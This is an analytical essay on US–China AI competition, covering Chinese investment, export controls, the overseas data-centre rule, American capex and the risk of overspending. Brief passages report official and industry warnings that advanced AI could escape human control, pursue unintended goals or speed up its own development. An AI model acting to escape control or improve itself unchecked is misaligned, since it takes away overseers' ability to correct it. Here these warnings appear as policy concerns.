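Most of the Chinese military's AI purchases are small experiments, while private companies build the country's most capable models. Their competition with American companies grew much more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. China has since spent far less on this competition than the United States, but its leading companies are still trying to match the best American models, and its government is spending heavily on chips and on putting AI to use. The lower spending therefore does not necessarily mean that China is refusing to race.

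### AI Plus and the spending gap

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI across the whole economy. The government launched it in 2024 and in August 2025 added targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a usage rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. He said they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

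Chinese leaders have also warned against wasteful investment. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about local governments copying one another, a long-standing problem in Chinese industry, rather than about an American plot. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to saying that China would not race. According to ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, he said in early 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends" or join in unrestrained international competition. He may only have wanted to reassure foreigners.

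The warnings do not seem to have had much effect. Yin Xiansheng (2026), in *美国下了一个“宇宙赌注”*, a commentary on America's "cosmic bet" on AI, reported that every province had included AI and computing power in its plan for 2026–30. By October 2026 China had nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures from Bloomberg Intelligence that Thorbecke (2026) cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

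Spending by Chinese companies is still far below American levels. The table combines figures from Chan and ChinaTalk.

| Who is spending | Plan | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $53 billion over three years | $18 billion |
| Bank of China's AI support programme | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion in 2026 | $650 billion |

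Alibaba is one of China's largest AI investors, but its yearly average is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies. Comparisons from August 2026 show a similar gap. In an article translated by a Chinese research institute (IPP Review, *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？*, 2026), Graham Allison estimated that Chinese AI companies were spending a tenth as much as the American giants. Yin put total Chinese investment at less than a fifth of the American total.

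These comparisons are rough because the American totals include some ordinary cloud computing, while investment figures for Chinese companies leave out the computing power they rent abroad. But the gap is too large to be explained by these differences. A fifth of $650 billion would be $130 billion, or about 0.7 percent of China's GDP. China could afford to spend more, though its AI companies might not be able to raise the money.

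### Keeping up on a smaller budget

Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with their rivals, so low spending is weaker evidence of a refusal to race than it would be if they had fallen far behind. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese survey of the AI competition.

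Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. American companies had stronger unreleased models, so the full gap was probably wider.

Chinese companies have kept up partly by making their models cheaper to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only about 104 billion of them to process each fragment of text. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Chinese companies also store the parameters less precisely, which saves memory but can make a model less accurate. American companies use both methods, but Chan thinks the methods matter more to Chinese companies because those companies have fewer chips.

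Following is also cheaper than leading. In a technique called distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have accused several Chinese rivals of doing this on a large scale through networks of disguised accounts. Chan takes the accusation seriously but thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, because the Chinese companies have also published real innovations.

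The founders of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek surprised American investors with its cheap and capable models in January 2025, said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal.

Some Chinese companies now want AI to help build its own successors. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called such self-improvement "a very plain idea". Founders have good reason to exaggerate their ambitions, since they need to attract money and staff, but their models suggest they are serious about competing.

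The state is helping to pay for this competition. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and state money has reportedly gone into DeepSeek. China has also reportedly drawn up a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan, just under $300 billion, on computing power. That would be very large by Chinese standards, but even if China spent it all in one year, it would be less than half of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

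The Bank of China's programme covers robots, new materials and small aircraft as well as chips and data centres, so not all of its money would go into frontier models. State banks also tend to prefer established technologies, which makes them unlikely to back a huge and risky attempt to build AGI.

Publishing models for anyone to use may be an asymmetric response, because American companies will find it harder to recover their investment if customers can get something almost as good for a fraction of the price. Zhou Li wrote that the Chinese approach posed a strong challenge to businesses that depend on keeping their models closed. But that challenge may be an effect of the policy rather than its purpose. Chinese companies also want foreign developers to adopt their models, and many of their researchers believe in sharing their work.

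### Does Beijing want general AI?

The Chinese government's ambitions are harder to judge than the companies'. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk set out the evidence on both sides in a staged debate in 2025.

People who think Beijing wants AGI can point to the timing of the Politburo's statement, which came a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when AGI was widely discussed. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and called the technology a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. Around the same time Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang.

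The sceptics' evidence is more specific. A few months after the Politburo's statement, the party newspaper People's Daily contrasted "general AI" with specialised AI, and described systems that could do several tasks rather than outthink people. The industry ministry then announced funding for general AI, but the target for the projects was data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, the best seats went to manufacturers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD.

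ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptics had the stronger case about the government. It also concluded that the question wrongly treated China as a single actor, since Liang could be racing towards AGI while the officials he met were thinking about factories.

Xi gave his fullest speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He supported open models and said that AI must always remain under human control. In *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded that week, writers for the newsletter ChinaTalk thought that Beijing still saw AI as a normal technology that, like the internet, a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping it reasonably secure. They put the chance of the state taking over a leading company's best model for its own use at only 15 percent. The host, Jordan Schneider, warned that Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly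 if a model did something frightening.

Party publications also discouraged grand expectations of AI. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*, an article in the party journal Red Flag Manuscript, described AI as a new tool of production, not a digital life form or a second kind of mind. He hoped China would stop imitating the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity.

Yang admitted that China still depended on other countries for the best training chips, and argued that foreign pressure could push it to find a better path. It is hard to tell how far his doubts came from necessity, because a country that cannot buy enough chips has an obvious reason to decide that it does not need them.

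### Looking for a Chinese trap belief

Some Chinese military writers had called the Third Offset Strategy a trap, but a brief search of Chinese-language sources found no official who had said the same of America's AI drive. Some officials may believe it privately or have said it in places the search missed.

The American project most likely to make China suspect that the United States meant to exhaust it was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese company SoftBank to spend $500 billion on data centres. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. Three months later, *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025), by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, assessed what the project meant for China. The Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the work, so it was closer to policymaking than most academic commentary.

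Li and Yang thought Stargate was a real attempt to develop AGI and preserve American leadership. They expected it to bring tighter controls on technology, stronger American competitors in foreign markets and more competition for talented researchers. They never considered that it might be a ploy to draw China into an exhausting race. They recommended that China increase government funding for AI, attract more private investment, build more data centres and concentrate its resources as the Americans were doing.

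Stargate was a private investment plan with political support, but they also made it sound far more like a government programme, with multi-year government contracts, the same priority as defence projects, limits on foreign board members and a system of ethical regulation. The contracts and the defence priority resemble a proposal that an advisory commission made to Congress in November 2024 for a separate "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

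Soviet analysts had made a similar mistake about the American space shuttle. In both cases, the analysts thought Washington had planned more than it had, and concluded that their own country should spend more. Overestimating a rival's planning can lead analysts to recommend matching the rival just as easily as it can lead them to suspect a trap.

Other Chinese specialists read American policy similarly. Zhou Li saw Stargate as an effort to consolidate the American advantage. In *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a study of Trump's second term, Lu and Cai (2025) described American AI policy as a security strategy that put innovation first and minimised regulation.

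Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in Guancha's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026) that American controls had grown from penalties on particular companies into restrictions on every stage of building frontier AI, from chip design to training. In her view, Washington was trying to deny China the technology. That aim is hard to reconcile with a plan to exhaust China, because a government that wanted China to waste money on giant data centres would have little reason to withhold the chips they need.

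Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing, the best-known Chinese critic of American AI spending, doubted that it would succeed. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, he compared American companies to Daoists seeking immortality. They hoped a general model would suddenly achieve enlightenment and surpass people in every field, which he thought might never happen. He compared Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who gradually improves at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals.

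Di expected American investment in AI to follow the pattern of the internet bubble, which burst after 1999, with speculation reaching hysteria and then collapsing between 2026 and 2030. This is close to believing that the American programme was a hoax, since he thought the search for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would probably fail. But he did not accuse the Americans of trying to fool China. He thought they were fooling themselves and sincerely feared that China might build superintelligence first.

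Di still wanted China to compete. He recommended that it use subsidies, loans and diplomacy to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. Under this plan, China would refuse to race for superintelligence but spend heavily to win customers. That spending could also be wasted if poor countries take the subsidised products and switch to something better later.

During 2026, Chinese commentators increasingly argued that America was the country at risk of overspending, drawing partly on American warnings. Allison, who had helped bring competitive strategies to the Pentagon in the 1980s, now warned that his own country was betting its economy on AI. Yin borrowed the argument and praised China for following a "portfolio strategy", in which AI is one important investment among several. He pointed out that AI might help to design a better warship but cannot immediately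 build the shipyard. In his account, the Americans had put themselves at risk without being lured into it, and China was wise not to do the same.

### Four explanations and a test

China's leaders spend less, perhaps because they suspect a trap, doubt that superintelligence is coming, lack chips, or have better uses for the money. Any of these reasons would explain modest spending today, but what would happen if chips became plentiful depends on which of them apply.

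| Explanation | What to expect if chips become plentiful |
|---|---|
| Trap belief | The government discourages giant training projects, and spending stays low |
| Doubt about superintelligence | China buys more chips but uses most of them to run models for industry and the public |
| Chip shortage | Companies quickly build much larger clusters to train frontier models |
| Economic priorities | AI spending rises gradually, in competition with robots, energy and other industries |

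A partial test came after Washington reopened sales of a weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, when Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. ChinaTalk described the same reluctance in July 2026. In its view, Beijing wanted companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to do without American chips for a while so that Chinese-made chips could replace them.

A belief that the race was a trap could explain why the Chinese government turned down American chips, but not why it was spending so much on making its own. Chan compares the Chinese chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, its factories have to pass each chip through older machines several times, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. A government that mainly feared being drawn into ruinous spending would have been more likely to buy the cheaper foreign chips.

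The shortage is therefore partly Beijing's own choice. Companies want more computing power now, but the government is willing to delay them to gain independence later. This fits the view that AI is a normal technology, since a delay of a few years matters much less if nobody is about to build a superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that China lacked belief in the race as well as chips. ChinaTalk cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000. Instead they were scattered among many smaller data centres, many of them underused. But some were much weaker than the best American chips, and the chips belonged to different companies and local governments, so no Chinese company could simply have collected them in one place.

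A shortage of chips is the best explanation for the companies' restraint. Their founders want AGI, and the companies rent computing power abroad when they can and have spent years finding ways to use less of it. They are also short of capital. In 2025 ChinaTalk found that none of the main Chinese start-ups, apart from DeepSeek, was valued above $3.3 billion, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If chips became plentiful, the companies would probably spend much more, but they would need richer investors or more state support to match American spending.

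Economic priorities, together with doubts about superintelligence, better explain the government's restraint. AI Plus directs money towards uses that should raise productivity soon, and the state is also paying for chips, robots and energy. Of the four explanations, the belief that the American programme is meant to exhaust China has the least support. No known official statement expresses it, the commissioned study of Stargate pointed towards more spending, and Chinese policy already includes a very expensive effort to replace American technology.

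Chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers may soon provide a better test than Nvidia's exports did of whether China has chosen to stay out of the frontier race, because buying them would not make the country dependent on the United States. Chan reported that Chinese companies had supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned 500,000. These chips are weaker than the best American ones, so the totals overstate how much computing power China will gain. If the government lets companies put most of them into giant training clusters, it will be hard to argue that China ever chose to stay out of the race.

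### The suspicion that slowing down is the trick

Chinese officials and state media have been much more willing to suspect American calls for restraint. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier" by improving its models more slowly. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) summarises the essay's main proposals: independent evaluators would work inside the leading companies, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards, and democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

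Amodei also wanted to slow China's AI progress. He asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought these measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

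China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the Anthropic CEO's warning about the dangers of Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, went further. It called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, attributed the warning to commercial interests. He also saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while treating it as a threat.

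Amodei's plan combines an American slowdown with chip controls on China. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and halves its speed, while China carries on as before. China gains half a month every month and draws level after six. If chip controls also halve China's speed, the United States keeps its lead. An American who sincerely fears dangerous AI therefore has reason to want the controls, because a slowdown without them might hand the lead to China. The plan looks suspicious from Beijing because an American who cared only about staying ahead would ask for the same controls.

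Washington did not want the plan, which weakens the claim that it served American hegemony. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had no power to impose his plan on anyone outside his own company.

The Chinese reaction is also evidence that Beijing did not see the AI race as a trap meant to exhaust China. If it had, it would have had less reason to resent an American's proposal to slow the race down. Calling the proposal an attempt to hold China back implies that the race is worth running. The evidence is not conclusive, because the chip controls alone would have angered any Chinese government. But Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, also found that Beijing saw calls to slow AI as attempts to hold China back.

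Mahnken noted that a state may want its rival either to waste money in a contest or to give the contest up. A government that suspects the first aim should spend less, but one that suspects the second should keep competing. In AI, Chinese officials and newspapers have mainly voiced the suspicion that a rival wants China to give up, which favours more spending.

### The Qiushi essay and the talks with Trump

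Beijing could share some of Amodei's fears even if it rejected his plan. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. A government safety framework included a warning that AI might begin to speed up its own development.

On 16 November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on governing AI internationally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment,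 called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

Qing wanted firm safety limits, early warning systems and human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and his essay did not call for a slowdown. He accused "individual countries" of using repeated export controls to split the AI industry and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Since trust was low, he proposed that governments begin with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

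Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. If Chinese leaders come to share that view, they will have less reason to treat AI as a normal technology, which would remove one of the main reasons for their restraint. They might then support limits on frontier AI, or decide that China must reach it first. Either change could come while chips are still scarce, and would then help show how much the leaders' doubts about superintelligence had been holding down spending.

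The two governments had planned talks in mid-September on the risks of frontier AI, and expected the subject might come up at a summit between Trump and Xi on 24 September. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Qiushi essay appeared. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. That would extend an understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

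China's short published account of the Shenzhen meeting added little detail. Keeping people involved in military decisions would not stop either country from training a more powerful model or building a larger data centre. Thorbecke had suggested in October that the two countries slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. Sharing information would be easier to accept than slowing down, because a government could do it even if it suspected that the other side's call for a slowdown was a trick.

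## The United States between AI overspending and imposing costs on China, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips away from China, which has made computing more expensive for Chinese companies. Over the same years American companies have spent far more on AI than their Chinese rivals, partly because they and the US government believe they are in a race with China. The United States may therefore be overspending while it imposes costs on China.

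### How chip controls raise Chinese costs

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips has to use more of the weaker ones. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for many years, compared the chips in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said Nvidia's H200, which Washington later cleared for sale to China, was probably twice as powerful as Huawei's current chips. If the two chips cost the same, a company using Huawei's would pay twice as much for the same computing power, plus the cost of extra buildings and electricity.

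The controls also encouraged the Chinese government to pay for a domestic chip industry. Graylin, who was in China when Washington sanctioned Huawei, recalls that officials rang his friends in the chip business the next day to offer money and customers. The government later made data centres buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers, which had struggled to sell products that were three to five years behind.

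American officials have mostly described the controls as a way to deny China technology, not to drain its budget. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In the same speech he said the controls on Russia had shown that such measures could also "impose costs on adversaries", but he did not give this as the reason for restricting China.

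Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that several of Biden's advisers came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. They feared that China would get there first, and the policy was meant to prevent that.

Officials under President Trump disagreed about the controls, but they were not arguing about how to exhaust China. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. An official who hoped China would waste money on chip factories would have wanted to give it that reason.

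Nobody can calculate a reliable cost-exchange ratio for the export controls. The main cost to the United States is lost sales at Nvidia and other companies, while China pays for more expensive computing and for subsidies to its chipmakers. Schelling's question about what else the money would have done also applies. If the subsidies produce factories that make good chips, China will have bought an industry it wanted anyway, and the United States will have lost a customer and some of its leverage.

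In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin thinks this is already happening. He accepts that the controls have limited Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in the short term, and that some controls might buy time in a war. But he estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington tightened its restrictions.

His comparison does not show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed sooner without them. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres and by training their models on the output of American models.

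### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the United States acted against the first of these methods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires companies to get a licence before using advanced American chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where American officials saw a risk of diversion, although many American-owned projects are exempt.

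Officials again explained the policy as an attempt to deny access to technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects to need twelve months or more per model if it loses all its overseas computing. With a twelve-month gap, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be an average of three months further behind the American frontier, even if each model were as close to it at release as before.

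American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two crackdowns as a joint threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese and American models at up to nine months. Raschka's estimate for the best Chinese open-weight model in early December was three months.

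These forecasts may prove too gloomy. Washington can grant licences, and Chinese companies that hope to change the policy have reason to exaggerate the harm. Companies can also switch to Chinese chips. Graylin says a Chinese food delivery company trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. If other companies do the same, the new rule will slow them down and raise their costs, but it will also bring Huawei more customers.

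### What American companies are spending

Five American companies plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans of the largest four have changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
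| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Not given | up to $88 billion |

Most of this money goes on data centres and the chips inside them, though Amazon spends some of its share on warehouses. The total is not far below the American defence budget of about $1 trillion.

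The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, that averages 3.63 percent of American output a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecommunications took in earlier booms.

So far this investment has done little for American output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened if data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of output, but about 1 percentage point of this was imported equipment, which does not add to American output. That left a gain of about 0.3 percent, and rising share prices encouraged more spending, which brought the total gain to about 0.6 percent.

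Furman's estimate covers only the effect of the extra demand, not any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, also found that the effect on productivity had been small.

His treatment of imports also helps correct a more alarming claim. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that without information processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That calculation removes the investment but not the imports that supplied much of it, so it overstates how much growth depended on AI.

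The boom has also coincided with weaker investment elsewhere. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of output in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories fell 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy*, explains that AI companies' demand for capital could contribute to this by raising the cost of borrowing for other industries. But factory building was also falling from a boom that government subsidies had helped create.

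AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and chipmakers cannot expand production quickly enough to supply everyone. Liberty Street Economics (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in May that AI demand had been raising prices for two years and that the increases were reaching buyers of consumer electronics. Memory chips are sold on a world market, so the American boom is probably having the unplanned effect of raising prices for Chinese households too.

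### Cheap Chinese models and American revenue

An American AI company has only a short time to earn back what it spends on a model. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model, then earns $2 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a better model replaces it six months later. The company earns $12 billion, a profit of $2 billion. If a free Chinese model almost as good appears after three months and takes half of the company's business, the company earns only $9 billion and loses $1 billion.

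Some of the conditions for this already exist. Graylin says that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Cursor, an American coding-software company, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026.

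High usage does not necessarily bring in much money, however. If all six models were used equally and the Chinese ones cost a tenth as much, the four Chinese models would account for only about 17 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many customers who buy directly from American companies.

There is little sign that Chinese competition has left American companies short of revenue. Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Carollo and colleagues found that AI model companies had grown extremely fast. They might have grown faster without Chinese competition, but nobody has shown by how much.

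There is also no good evidence that Beijing planned to undercut them. Graylin attributes the free models to competition among Chinese companies. Alibaba wanted more cloud computing customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. He says officials at first reproached DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, and accepted the practice only after seeing how well it was received abroad. His account relies partly on what he heard in the industry, but it is consistent with companies such as ByteDance and Tencent keeping some of their models closed.

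The Chinese government could still use cheap models as a deliberate and inexpensive way to impose costs on American companies, since it can put pressure on Chinese companies when it thinks national interests are at stake.

American chip controls may protect those companies. In the example above, a Chinese model that arrived after nine months instead of three would be too late to take any of the revenue. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the controls it supports on security grounds, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them.

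### Who pays if the returns disappoint

Graylin is one of the most persistent critics of American spending. In the interview he said the United States was spending over $1 trillion a year to stay 2 or 3 percent ahead of Chinese companies that spent $50–80 billion. He thought the country was betting on a permanent advantage it would never gain, because rivals copy AI advances quickly. He also warned that a crash could cause enough unrest at home to make a war with China more likely.

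Some of his figures need care. His American total is higher than the five companies' plans, and a small gap on a benchmark, or standard test, can accompany a larger one in difficult work. He said building a gigawatt of data centres used to cost $10–12 billion and now costs $45–50 billion. The lower figure is close to the usual price of the buildings and power systems without chips, so he may have been comparing different things. But his basic worry does not depend on these numbers. If customers pay less each year for the same quality of AI while data centres become more expensive, companies must keep finding many more customers or much more valuable uses.

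Chinese commentators such as Yin have given similar warnings. In the Malay Mail in May 2026, Phar Kim Beng and Yu-wai Vic Li, scholars based in Malaysia and Britain, suggested that Beijing might be content to wait, because it "may simply believe America is exhausting itself". They quoted no Chinese official saying so, and added that an American collapse would badly hurt China too.

Supporters of the spending can answer that private investors are taking the risk, and that those investors may be right. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, uses investment data to infer what the largest technology firms expect. It argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. In the paper's model, a boom large enough to justify the spending would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This shows how optimistic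 the firms are, but not whether they are right.

Private funding weakens the comparison with the Soviet Union. Soviet ministries spent public money on weapons that earned nothing at home, and the arms industry was politically strong enough to defend its orders. American companies are building data centres whose services they can sell, and their shareholders can object to the spending, a pressure Soviet generals never faced. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending.

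American spending on data centres is also a smaller share of output than Soviet defence spending was. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent, or $840 billion a year. Adding the whole defence budget would bring the total to roughly 5.5 percent. Most credible estimates of the Soviet defence burden in 1980 were at least twice that.

But the public would share the losses. A few technology companies make up such a large part of the American stock market that many people's savings depend on them. In the third quarter, all of the five largest investors except Microsoft spent more on buildings, equipment and other investments than their operations brought in. The companies are also borrowing more, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that some of the arrangements hide the real risk. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that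 this borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

Furman expects milder effects. In his model, if the data centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, a far smaller drop than in a recession. But models of this kind are poor at predicting financial panics, so the damage could be greater.

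The government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but its direct exposure to AI is small compared with that of private investors. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, while the five companies plan to spend about 460 times as much in 2026. The government's exposure would grow quickly if it decided to rescue a failing AI company to stay ahead of China.

### Why Washington does not suspect a trap

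Eisenhower could act on his suspicion of Moscow because he controlled the defence budget he wanted to limit. Trump can influence AI companies through permits, taxes and regulations, but he does not decide how many data centres they build. Even if his advisers thought the AI race was a trap, they would have no large federal AI budget to cut.

The United States has little reason to suspect that China is trying to exhaust it through an AI race. China has no giant AI programme for the United States to match, and Chinese companies spend only a fraction of what American companies do. Claims of an enormous Chinese effort have often come from Americans who stood to gain from a larger American effort.

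Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

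Others also found it useful to cite competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, though he may have meant only government or military spending. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead.

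Like the Soviet design bureaus that welcomed SDI, these companies used a rival's programme to argue for what they already wanted. But self-interest does not make the argument wrong, and Transformer accepts that some people who made it had genuine and reasonable concerns. Transformer is not entirely neutral either, since its main funder also financed research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's policy, and has close links with Anthropic.

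Officials in Washington who came to doubt that AGI was near still believed in a race with China, but they redefined it as a contest for customers. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. In China, by contrast, similar doubts about superintelligence seem to have held down government spending on frontier models.

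Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more serious case for staying in the race, because he also thinks the race is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a slowdown partly because he feared that AI, which was beginning to help build its own successors, might outrun people's ability to control it.

Amodei does not think the United States can stop alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects moved ahead, he thought, they would take risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and China might be able to dominate democracies militarily. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable".

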